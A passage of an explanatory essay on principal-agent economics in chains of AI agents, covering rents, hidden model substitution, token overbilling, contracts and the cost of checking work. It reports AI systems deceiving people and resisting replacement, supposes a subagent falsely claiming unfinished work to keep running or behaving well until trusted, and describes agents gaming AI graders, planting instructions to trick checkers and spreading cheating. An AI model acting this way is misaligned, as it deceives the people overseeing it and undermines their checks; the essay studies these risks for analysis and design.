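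Separate services could cause something closer to a rent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. An agent scored only on the quality of its work might ask for a budget of 10,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, when 6,000 would do. The agent would use up the other 4,000, which is worse for the parties as a whole than a rent that only moves money between them.

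The owner can subtract a penalty of any size for wasted tokens from the agent's training score. Limited liability does not apply, because the penalty does not require the agent to have money. The penalty works only if the owner can detect the waste during training and the agent continues to behave the same way afterwards.

### Agents that serve different firms

An agent can obey its owner perfectly and still collect a rent for that owner. Suppose a firm tells its agent to maximize the firm's profit as the intermediary in the one-supplier example. The principal promises 0.5, and the agent offers the supplier 0.25, as a human intermediary would, because offering more would reduce the firm's profit.

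Owners may want their agents to bargain harder than they would themselves. Hadfield and Koh point out that a negotiator who is less eager for a deal tends to get better terms, and that an owner can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human employee's. If every owner chooses a less eager agent, more deals will fail.

It may be unclear whom an agent serves. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when they influence an agent that supposedly works for its user. For example, a shopping agent might favour sellers that pay its developer a commission. The agent would then be collecting a rent for the developer, although the user would see a chain with only one owner.

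A firm that sells AI services knows things its customers do not, including which model did the work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider could advertise one model and secretly use a cheaper one, for all requests or a random selection. Such swaps are hard to detect from the answers alone. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test detected the swapping at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 7% of the time. Cai and colleagues also discuss hardware that could prove which model ran, if providers would adopt it.

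Providers usually charge by the token, and the customer cannot see how many tokens the model generated. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider can claim that it produced four shorter ones, which doubles the bill without changing the text. They prove that, among pricing rules that add up a price for each token, only charging in proportion to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes instead that providers open their records to a trusted auditor.

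A provider that charges by the character can still make its answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests five ways to do so and finds that all of them raise the bill substantially while the answers stay about as useful. Customers can look for padding by asking for longer answers. If the request has little effect, the provider may already have lengthened them.

Using a cheaper model and padding an answer are hidden actions. The provider's cost of running a model is hidden information. A false token count has elements of both, because the provider misreports a fact it learned only after agreeing to the job.

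In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) design payments for a provider whose choice of model and cost are both hidden from the principal. The provider cannot pay the principal, so the principal can only reward good results. Suppose a weak model costs nothing to run and passes a test half the time, while a strong one passes three-quarters of the time. The principal knows only that the strong model costs the provider between 0.06 and 0.1 per task.

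A bonus of 0.4 for passing the test makes the strong model worth using at any of these costs, and pays out 0.3 on average. If the true cost is 0.06, the provider keeps 0.24. If the principal had known the cost, a bonus of 0.24 would have been enough, and the provider would have kept 0.12. So half the provider's rent comes from its hidden action and half from its hidden information. In tests on real benchmarks, Saig and colleagues found that allowing for an unknown cost made contracts only slightly more expensive, but the extra expense grows with the principal's uncertainty.

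### When the provider chooses both model and effort

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, show that a provider can earn a rent even when everyone knows its costs. The provider secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens to spend. The principal sees only how accurate the work is and pays the provider a share α of its value. A model that spends x tokens reaches an accuracy of

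M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. If a token costs c, the provider spends nothing unless its share is above τ = c/(Mk). Above that level, it spends tokens until the next one would cost more than it earns. The principal's best share is √τ.

For example, let M be 100 and τ be 0.04, and count each point of accuracy as worth 1. The principal offers the provider 20% of the value, and the provider reaches an accuracy of 80. The principal keeps 64, and the provider keeps 9.6 after paying for its tokens, for a total gain of 73.6. If the provider received the full value of its work, it would reach an accuracy of 96, and the total gain would be 83.1. Sreenivas and Larson confirm that an upfront fee would achieve this outcome, but that limited liability rules out such a fee.

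The hidden choice of model raises the rent further. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formula to small models answering mathematics problems. In one pair, the stronger model could reach an accuracy of 82 and the weaker one 50, and they assumed that the stronger one cost four times as much per token. By their figures, a principal that could specify the stronger model would pay a share of 23% and keep 49.0. Because it cannot, it must pay about 37%, the share at which the provider chooses to switch to the stronger model. The principal then keeps 44.6, and the provider's profit rises from 4.6 to 14.0.

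A simple learning program given none of these figures found a similar strategy by trial and error, switching models at a share of 41%. Three larger language models, told to maximize profit, also moved towards the stronger model as the share rose, though they spent fewer tokens than they should have. AI agents with a profit goal can therefore find such rents without anyone explaining the theory to them.

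Sreenivas and Larson study a single provider, but their model extends easily to a chain. Suppose an intermediary without money passes on the work and sets the provider's share in secret. The results below again use M = 100 and τ = 0.04.

| Intermediaries | Share the principal promises | Share the provider receives | Accuracy | Principal keeps | Intermediaries and provider keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
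| 0 | 20% | 20% | 80 | 64.0 | 9.6 | 73.6 |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 60 | 45.0 | 11.3 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 29% | 7% | 42 | 29.8 | 10.0 | 39.8 |

Each intermediary reduces the principal's profit by about a third, even though nobody's costs are hidden. Unlike in Calvo and Wellisz's model, shirking compounds here because each intermediary decides how much to pass on and keeps the rest. The provider therefore has less reason to spend tokens with each added intermediary.

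These contracts assume that the principal sets the terms. But Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that AI providers today set their own prices and customers have little say. A chain of services with posted prices works more like the manufacturer and retailer than like a hierarchy of contracts. Markups can still stack, but each seller has to guess how much its customer would pay.

### Deposits and competition

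A large AI company can afford to pay for its place in a chain, but its agents usually own nothing. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents instead stake their reputations, meaning a public record of how well they have performed. An agent loses something by damaging its reputation only if that reputation would have brought it profitable work, so the principal still pays for honesty through the margins on later jobs. An agent can also create an identity as soon as it starts running, so it can easily abandon a bad record.

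Hadfield and Koh describe two legal remedies. The law could require every agent to have a registered owner who answers for what it does, although courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. Or it could make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes penalizing an agent when one that it hired fails. The penalty gives the hiring agent a reason to choose carefully, but it does not reveal what the work cost.

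AI tasks are often small and numerous, which could make deposits more affordable. In the one-supplier example, an intermediary that pays 0.25 for a promise of 1 either gains or loses 0.25 on each job. Over 10,000 jobs with unrelated costs, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and a reserve of 75, less than 1% of the value of the work, would almost always cover the shortfall. But if one provider's cost per token determines the cost of every job, the intermediary gains or loses on all of them together and could lose 2,500.

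A fee works only if the intermediary pays it before approaching suppliers, but an AI agent could collect quotes from hundreds of suppliers in the seconds before it signs. The principal could block the agent's outside communication until it signs, but only if the principal controls the computer the agent runs on.

Competition may limit rents more than deposits do. Many firms can run the same freely available model, and a customer's software can switch between them quickly. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* found that having more suppliers also reduces the loss from a single intermediary. However, that result assumes the suppliers' costs are independent, and firms that run the same model on the same chips have similar costs.

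Competition also disciplines providers only on what customers can compare. Suppose a job costs a provider 1 with the advertised model and 0.3 with a substitute. If rivals push the price down to 1, an honest provider earns nothing and a dishonest one earns 0.7. At a price of 0.8, only dishonest providers can stay in business. Unless customers can detect the substitution, fiercer competition makes cheating more common.

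AI sellers may also avoid competing. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in laboratory experiments and in real markets. They add that a company selling agents to several competitors could profit by supplying agents that do this well.

### Agents with goals of their own

An agent may also pursue aims that nobody gave it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' tools apply to such agents. A supervising agent does not see what its subagent reads or how it reasons. The supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted replacement, which suggests that a subagent's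 aims can differ from its supervisor's.

They match this behaviour to the two standard cases. An agent that secretly works against its principal now is taking a hidden action, while one that behaves well until it is trusted is hiding information about what kind of agent it is.

This is a convincing case for answering yes to the first two questions, but it does not establish that a rent exists. Rauba and colleagues discuss "agency loss", the gap between what the principal wanted and what it got, and acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with an AI agent would be. A subagent that hides what it has read can mislead, but it earns a rent only if the principal gives it something it values in return for the truth.

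A subagent that wants to keep running could claim that ten more hours of work remain when it knows its task is finished. If the principal promised it ten hours of running time elsewhere for admitting that it was done, those hours would be a rent. More likely, the principal would check the work, restrict the agent or retrain it. The loss from a misleading agent would then consist of bad decisions and the resources spent on checking.

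Such losses can compound too. If each of four agents in a chain independently leaves out something essential 10% of the time, the principal gets a complete report in 66% of cases. Williamson's fixed loss per level describes this better than McAfee and McMillan's rents do, because removing the agents' profits would not prevent the omissions.

It is also uncertain whether today's agents respond to rewards of their own. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two language models 240 times on tasks with checkable answers. Wording the prompt in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on success. Assigning more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats these resources as a possible incentive, but they would help an agent whether or not it wanted them. The experiment therefore does not show that the models would work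 harder to earn a reward. A trial of this size could also have missed a small effect of the wording.

Rauba and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that developers train AI agents to maximize objectives, so economic models may fit them better than they fit people. But an agent successfully trained this way need not want payment, and Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is trying to achieve. For now, there is much stronger evidence that agents collect rents for firms than that they would keep rents for themselves.

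### Doing without the middle tiers

AI could also reduce rents by shortening the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that firms have left decisions to local managers because much of what the managers knew was hard to write down, and headquarters could not have processed it all anyway. They argue that AI weakens both reasons.

In their model, headquarters can either own the assets of N local units or leave them to the managers. Central ownership is certain to be better if

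λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In this formula, K is the number of units whose information headquarters can process, and λ is how many times more valuable an extra investment becomes when headquarters coordinates the units. α is the fraction of an investment's uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. With 21 units and α at 0.5, λ must be above 4.65 if headquarters can handle only seven units, but only above 1.55 if it can handle all 21.

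Such a shift began well before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell its shops when to bake, which cookies to make and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to centralize many more decisions, except in unusual situations with little data and in places where messages arrive too slowly. For example, a rover on Mars has to act for itself because a signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach it.

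Their model is about who should own assets, not how much people can charge for private information, and the answers to those two questions can differ. Mrs. Fields could collect information from its shops because it ran them. But an independent supplier that knows its cost is 0.2 can keep that to itself, however much information the customer's AI could process. AI therefore helps more with removing a tier that gathers and summarizes information than with learning what another firm wants to hide.

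*The Headless Firm* (2026) describes a single coordinating agent that could in theory manage millions of specialized ones by checking their results instead of supervising how they work. In the one-supplier example, replacing three intermediaries with such an agent would raise the principal's expected payoff from 0.031 to 0.25 if the agent served the principal. The payoff would not reach 0.5 if the supplier belonged to another firm, because checking the result does not reveal what the work cost the supplier.

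## What is known about checking and depth in AI systems

An AI model can read a report or test a program in seconds, for very little money. If checks become almost free, a principal might be able to pass work through any number of tiers, depending on why long chains fail. Agents in the chain can collect rents, make errors, or slightly change the instructions they pass on, and a check that stops one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

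### What a free check would change

Suppose, for illustration, that each handoff between agents introduces a serious mistake 10% of the time. After ten handoffs, the work is sound in 35% of cases. If a check at each handoff catches nine in ten mistakes and the agents correct them, the error rate per handoff falls to 1%, and the work is sound in 90% of cases. Without checks, a chain is that reliable only if it has a single handoff. So if errors limit a chain's length, good checks can make it about ten times as long.

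Instructions can drift even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, a principal asks for a drug's side effects in children. Its agent asks a second agent about young patients, and the second asks a third about people under 25. Each answer passes the check of the agent that asked for it, but the principal may get a report that is mostly about young adults. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that such mismatches can spread quickly down a chain if each agent carries out any request that does not break a firm rule. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a human. A checker can also catch the drift, but only if it compares the final report with the principal's original request.

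To reduce rents from private costs, the principal has to see costs or prices. Testing the finished work does not affect these rents. AI could read a million invoices cheaply, but another firm still has to provide them, and they have to be genuine.

| Problem | What the principal needs to check | Does testing the finished work help? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Whether the work is right | Yes |
| Drift in instructions | Whether the work answers the original request | Only if the tester has that request |
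| Rents from hidden effort | Effort, or the quality it produces | Yes, if the test is accurate |
| Rents from private costs | Costs, or the prices paid lower down | No |

An agent's knowledge may also become harder to check as AI improves. Rauba and colleagues note that more advanced models may reason in a form that people cannot read.

### Proofs are cheap to check

Mathematics comes closest to effortless verification. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its AI took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

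Martin (2026) describes a second run in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. One agent led 999 helpers. They used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and a program graded the proofs they submitted.

Lean stops a false step from getting into the proof, however many agents have worked on it. The set-up also limited drift, because Anthropic gave the team 60 exact statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones. A result counted only if it proved one of those statements, however loosely the lead had described the task. Few other tasks have such a precise definition of success.

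Correct steps did not guarantee that the agents could work together. Martin reports that early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements were still unproved and ready to work on.

Lean also shows little about how much work a proof needed. It accepted both proofs, although the first was seven times as long and took three times as many tokens to write. The second team had some advantages, including 47 results already proved in the first run, so the difference does not measure waste. But if an outside firm had sold Anthropic the first proof and charged by the token, Lean would have confirmed the proof without showing whether the bill was reasonable. Here all the agents worked for one owner, so nobody could collect a rent.

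The team of 1,000 was wide rather than deep, since the lead assigned work directly to the helpers. Its success suggests that one coordinator can use a great many workers when their work takes little effort to check, but it is not evidence about long chains of delegation.

### Research ideas are hard to judge

No tool can check a research proposal the way Lean checks a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using experienced researchers' opinions as the correct answers.

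The researchers often disagreed. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%. After discussion, it was 68% for the judgments they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs for the test.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgments on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

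Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this test of judgment. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable had used very few tokens and no web search. More effort might improve both the researchers' and the model's judgments, but each check would then take more time and computation.

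Other tests of AI judges had similar results. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking of proposals than individual human reviewers did. A model could give scores close to the panel's average and still put the proposals in the wrong order. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 spotted only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 56%, but the model also rejected 26% of the sound ones.

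An inaccurate judge creates rents even if it costs nothing to run. Suppose careful work costs a supplier 0.1 more than careless work, and the principal pays a bonus only when the judge approves. A judge that is right 60% of the time approves 60% of careful work and 40% of careless work. Careful work therefore raises the chance of a bonus by only 20 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 0.5, compared with 0.1 if the judge were always right.

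| How often the judge is right | Bonus needed | Average payment for careful work | Supplier's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 77% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

(The percentages in *TASTE* come from comparing pairs, so they do not translate directly into approval rates for single pieces of work.)

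The principal could ask more judges. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 judges, it is right 85% of the time. But 25 copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and judges may share a bias with the agents they judge.

Agents may also learn what their judges like. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is only one user's impression. However, high benchmark scores do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities,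 met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Rejecting bad work may not be enough

Bad work can do harm even when it is checked, because the checker has to read it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could put instructions in its work that trick the AI checking it. They also describe prompts that spread like viruses, making an agent misbehave and then reproducing themselves.

As a hypothetical example, if agents cheated on 2% of jobs and a checker missed one cheat in ten, 0.2% of all jobs would contain undetected cheating. If cheating spread from agent to agent until it affected 40% of jobs, that share would rise to 4%, even though the checker would be no less accurate.

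Vaid's findings also cast doubt on checks that agents carry out on each other. In a chain, an agent has to look at its subordinate's work to check it, so it is exposed to any cheating in that work. If this exposure leads the checker to cheat too, it may be least reliable when its subordinate has cheated. The principal could keep rejected work away from other agents, but a shared database like the one in Anthropic's proof would make this harder.

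This kind of cheating is a hidden-action problem. It could spread even if no owner profited from it, and seeing what each supplier was paid would not stop it.

### Paying for a closer look

Since accurate checks are often expensive, a principal may want to save them for suspicious work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that cannot see which AI model its provider uses. The principal gets a rough signal for free, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer evaluation. The contract sets in advance which signals lead to that evaluation and what the provider earns for each result. The provider never has to pay the principal.

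Inspection can use up the principal's entire gain from a deal. In one example, a strong model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2, while a weak model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The free signal is uninformative, and inspection costs 1. To get the strong model, the principal has to pay 1 to the provider and 1 for inspection, so it keeps nothing.

The principal could instead inspect one job in ten and pay 10 whenever the inspection finds good work. The provider still expects to earn 1 from using the strong model, but inspections cost 0.1 per job, so the principal keeps 0.9 on average. If it inspected one job in a hundred and paid 100, it would keep 0.99. Large rewards make rare inspections effective, as large fines do, but they also work when the provider has no money to pay a fine.

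Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical, because the rewards would eventually exceed any budget and even a slightly cautious provider would refuse the gamble. They therefore study two more realistic cases. In the first, the principal cannot commit to how often it will inspect. In the second, inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a closer look at a program reveals bugs. In the example, the principal keeps nothing in either case. In the second case, inspecting one job in ten would mean promising 10 for every job, although each is worth only 2. Saig and colleagues prove that random inspection can still help under these limits in some other settings.

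Finding the best contract can also be difficult. A computer can find it efficiently when there are only a few possible models or when the evaluations' results are independent of each other. In general, though, the problem is NP-hard, and even getting within a fixed percentage of the best result is believed to require an impractical amount of computation for large cases.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for two sets of benchmark data. In the first, three OpenAI models answered 805 questions, and people compared each answer with one from GPT-4. The researchers assumed that an answer that beat GPT-4's was worth $2 to the principal. Under the best contract, people compared only the short answers, and the principal paid $0.47 for a short answer that won and $0.03 for any long answer. The principal gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that did not use an answer's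 length to decide whether to inspect it.

The second set consisted of 500 software bugs, with a small batch of two tests and a larger batch of eight. When tests cost little, it was best for the principal to run the larger batch if the program had passed both tests in the small batch. At a higher cost, it was best to run it only if the program had failed both. At a still higher cost, it was best never to run it.

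Saig and colleagues worked out how a single profit-maximizing provider would respond to these contracts. They did not test the contracts on real providers or study a chain. In a chain, saving the expensive checks for suspicious work would lower the average cost of checking each tier. Because the checks measure quality, they would reduce the rent from secretly using a cheaper model, but not the rent from private costs.

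### How many agents one supervisor can watch

A principal that delegates checking has to give the checker a reason to do it. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a supervisor in charge of n workers. The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort, and the measure gets less accurate as the team grows. The supervisor can make the measure more accurate by spending resources at a cost of k per unit, but the principal cannot see how much the supervisor spends.

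In the model, the principal ties the supervisor's pay to the team's measured output. Better monitoring makes that pay less erratic without raising its average, so the supervisor will monitor if it dislikes risk, but not otherwise. Ray suggests that AI agents may dislike risk in a practical sense, because an agent could run out of money and have to shut down if its pay fell too low. An agent with no budget of its own would not have this reason to avoid risk.

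The best team size depends on the cost of supervision. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to n^γ, the best n is proportional to

k^(−1/(γ−1)).

When γ is 2, halving the cost of supervision doubles both the best team size and the principal's profit. When γ is 3, both rise by 41%. The workers' bonus rate stays the same in either case. The supervisor must also be paid, so when γ is 2, hiring one is profitable only if it allows a team more than twice as large as the principal would choose without one.

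In this model, teams are wider when supervision takes fewer resources, and wider teams need fewer tiers. Reaching 1,000 workers takes three steps of delegation if each agent can direct ten others, but only one step if a single agent can direct them all. AI checks that take few resources might therefore shorten chains instead of lengthening them, as the team of one lead and 999 helpers suggests.

Nobody earns a rent in Ray's model, because the principal sets each agent's fixed pay so that the agent only just accepts the job. That may require an agent to pay the principal. If the supervisor had limited liability, it could keep a rent, like the checkers in the earlier examples.

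### Passing checks up the chain

If agent A hires agent B, and B hires agent C, A may be unable to inspect C's work because it has no contract with C and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one directly below it. B would evaluate C's work and send A a signed report with, for example, a quality score and the computing hours C used. A would then check B's own work and confirm that B had verified C's. If C's work later failed, A would hold B responsible, and B would have to recover its loss from C.

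They also want agents to delegate only tasks that somebody can verify. If a task is too subjective or too complex to check, the agent should keep breaking it into smaller pieces until each one can be checked with an available test. Smaller pieces are easier to check, but there may be more handoffs, and correct pieces can still add up to the wrong answer.

A signature proves who wrote a report, but not that the report is true. B might overstate C's computing hours if A reimburses B for them, and C might agree to confirm the figure for a share of the money. Under the proposal, a trusted third party would certify B's monitoring, which would help if that party did not depend on B for its income.

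Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring agents to post a bond before starting work in markets where quality is hard to judge. The payer could challenge the work within a set period by posting a matching bond, and a panel of people or AI agents would settle any dispute that software could not resolve. This could deter poor work from agents that otherwise have nothing to lose.

Whether the bond would also reduce an intermediary's rent depends on when the intermediary loses it. In the one-supplier example, a deposit of 0.25 removes the rent because the intermediary forfeits it whenever the supplier turns down its offer. If the intermediary lost the bond only for bad work, it would still offer the supplier too little, because it would keep the bond if the supplier refused. Another part of the proposal is closer to the deposit, because an agent that failed to complete a job might have to pay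 any difference in price if the principal had to find a replacement.

Long chains also make it hard to tell who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent that accepts the liability is in effect selling insurance. It will charge for the risk, and it can honour the promise only if it or its owner has enough money to pay.

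All this checking takes time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues expect that small, routine tasks would often not be worth delegating under such a system. They also expect competing agents to skip expensive safety checks to offer lower prices, and argue for compulsory checks in areas such as finance and health data. Their framework is a proposal to guide future protocols, and they report no trials of how well the checks would work in a long chain.

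### When developers build chains that are too deep

The people who decide how long a chain should be may not bear all of its costs. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, models developers who divide a sequence of tasks among AI agents. Each handoff can lose context, require extra auditing and make it less clear who is responsible for the result. A regulator sets the share of these costs that the developers bear. Hoshino proves that if the share is less than 100%, the developers create more handoffs than is best for everyone together.

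Suppose the nth handoff is worth 4/n to a developer because it allows more specialized agents, so the first is worth 4, the second 2, and the third 1.33. Each handoff costs 0.9 in total, including harm to customers.

| Share of the cost the developer bears | Handoffs the developer chooses | Total gain after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 8 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 17 | −1.5 |

A developer that bears a quarter of the cost keeps adding handoffs until the whole chain does more harm than good. The developer still profits because other people bear the rest.

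A chain of AI agents can be too short because the principal pays the rents itself, or too long because somebody else pays for the chain's mistakes. A company whose agents all work for it avoids the rents, but its customers may still bear some of the cost of its handoffs.

Cheaper checks would lower the cost of each handoff and so make somewhat longer chains worthwhile, but they would not by themselves stop developers from making chains too long. In Hoshino's formula, the loss depends only on the share of the handoff cost that developers avoid, not on the size of that cost. Checks are more useful for enforcing liability, for example by showing which handoff caused a failure. When the regulator chooses the best share, the remaining loss is proportional to the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost removes about three-quarters of the loss.

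### Measuring depth and rents

Hoshino's theorem assumes the cost of a handoff, much as Williamson assumed the loss at each level of management. The 10% error rate used above is also an assumption. The right depth for a real chain depends heavily on such numbers, and results from wide teams are a poor guide to them. Anthropic's two proofs differed in the number of agents, the tools and the amount of guidance, but neither run tested the effect of passing the same work through more tiers.

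A direct test of depth would give chains of different lengths the same task, model and token budget. It would need to count mistakes separately from departures from the original request, since better checks at each tier might reduce the mistakes without reducing the departures. It would also need a version in which every agent could see the original request, to measure how much of the loss comes from passing instructions along.

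None of the studies of checking discussed here measures a rent, which would require agents with different owners and a record of what each agent's own work cost. Ray and Hoshino prove theorems, Saig and colleagues calculate payments from benchmark data, and the agents in Anthropic's proofs shared an owner. Sreenivas and Larson came closer when they told language models to maximize profit and watched them switch models as their share rose, but that experiment had one provider and no intermediary.
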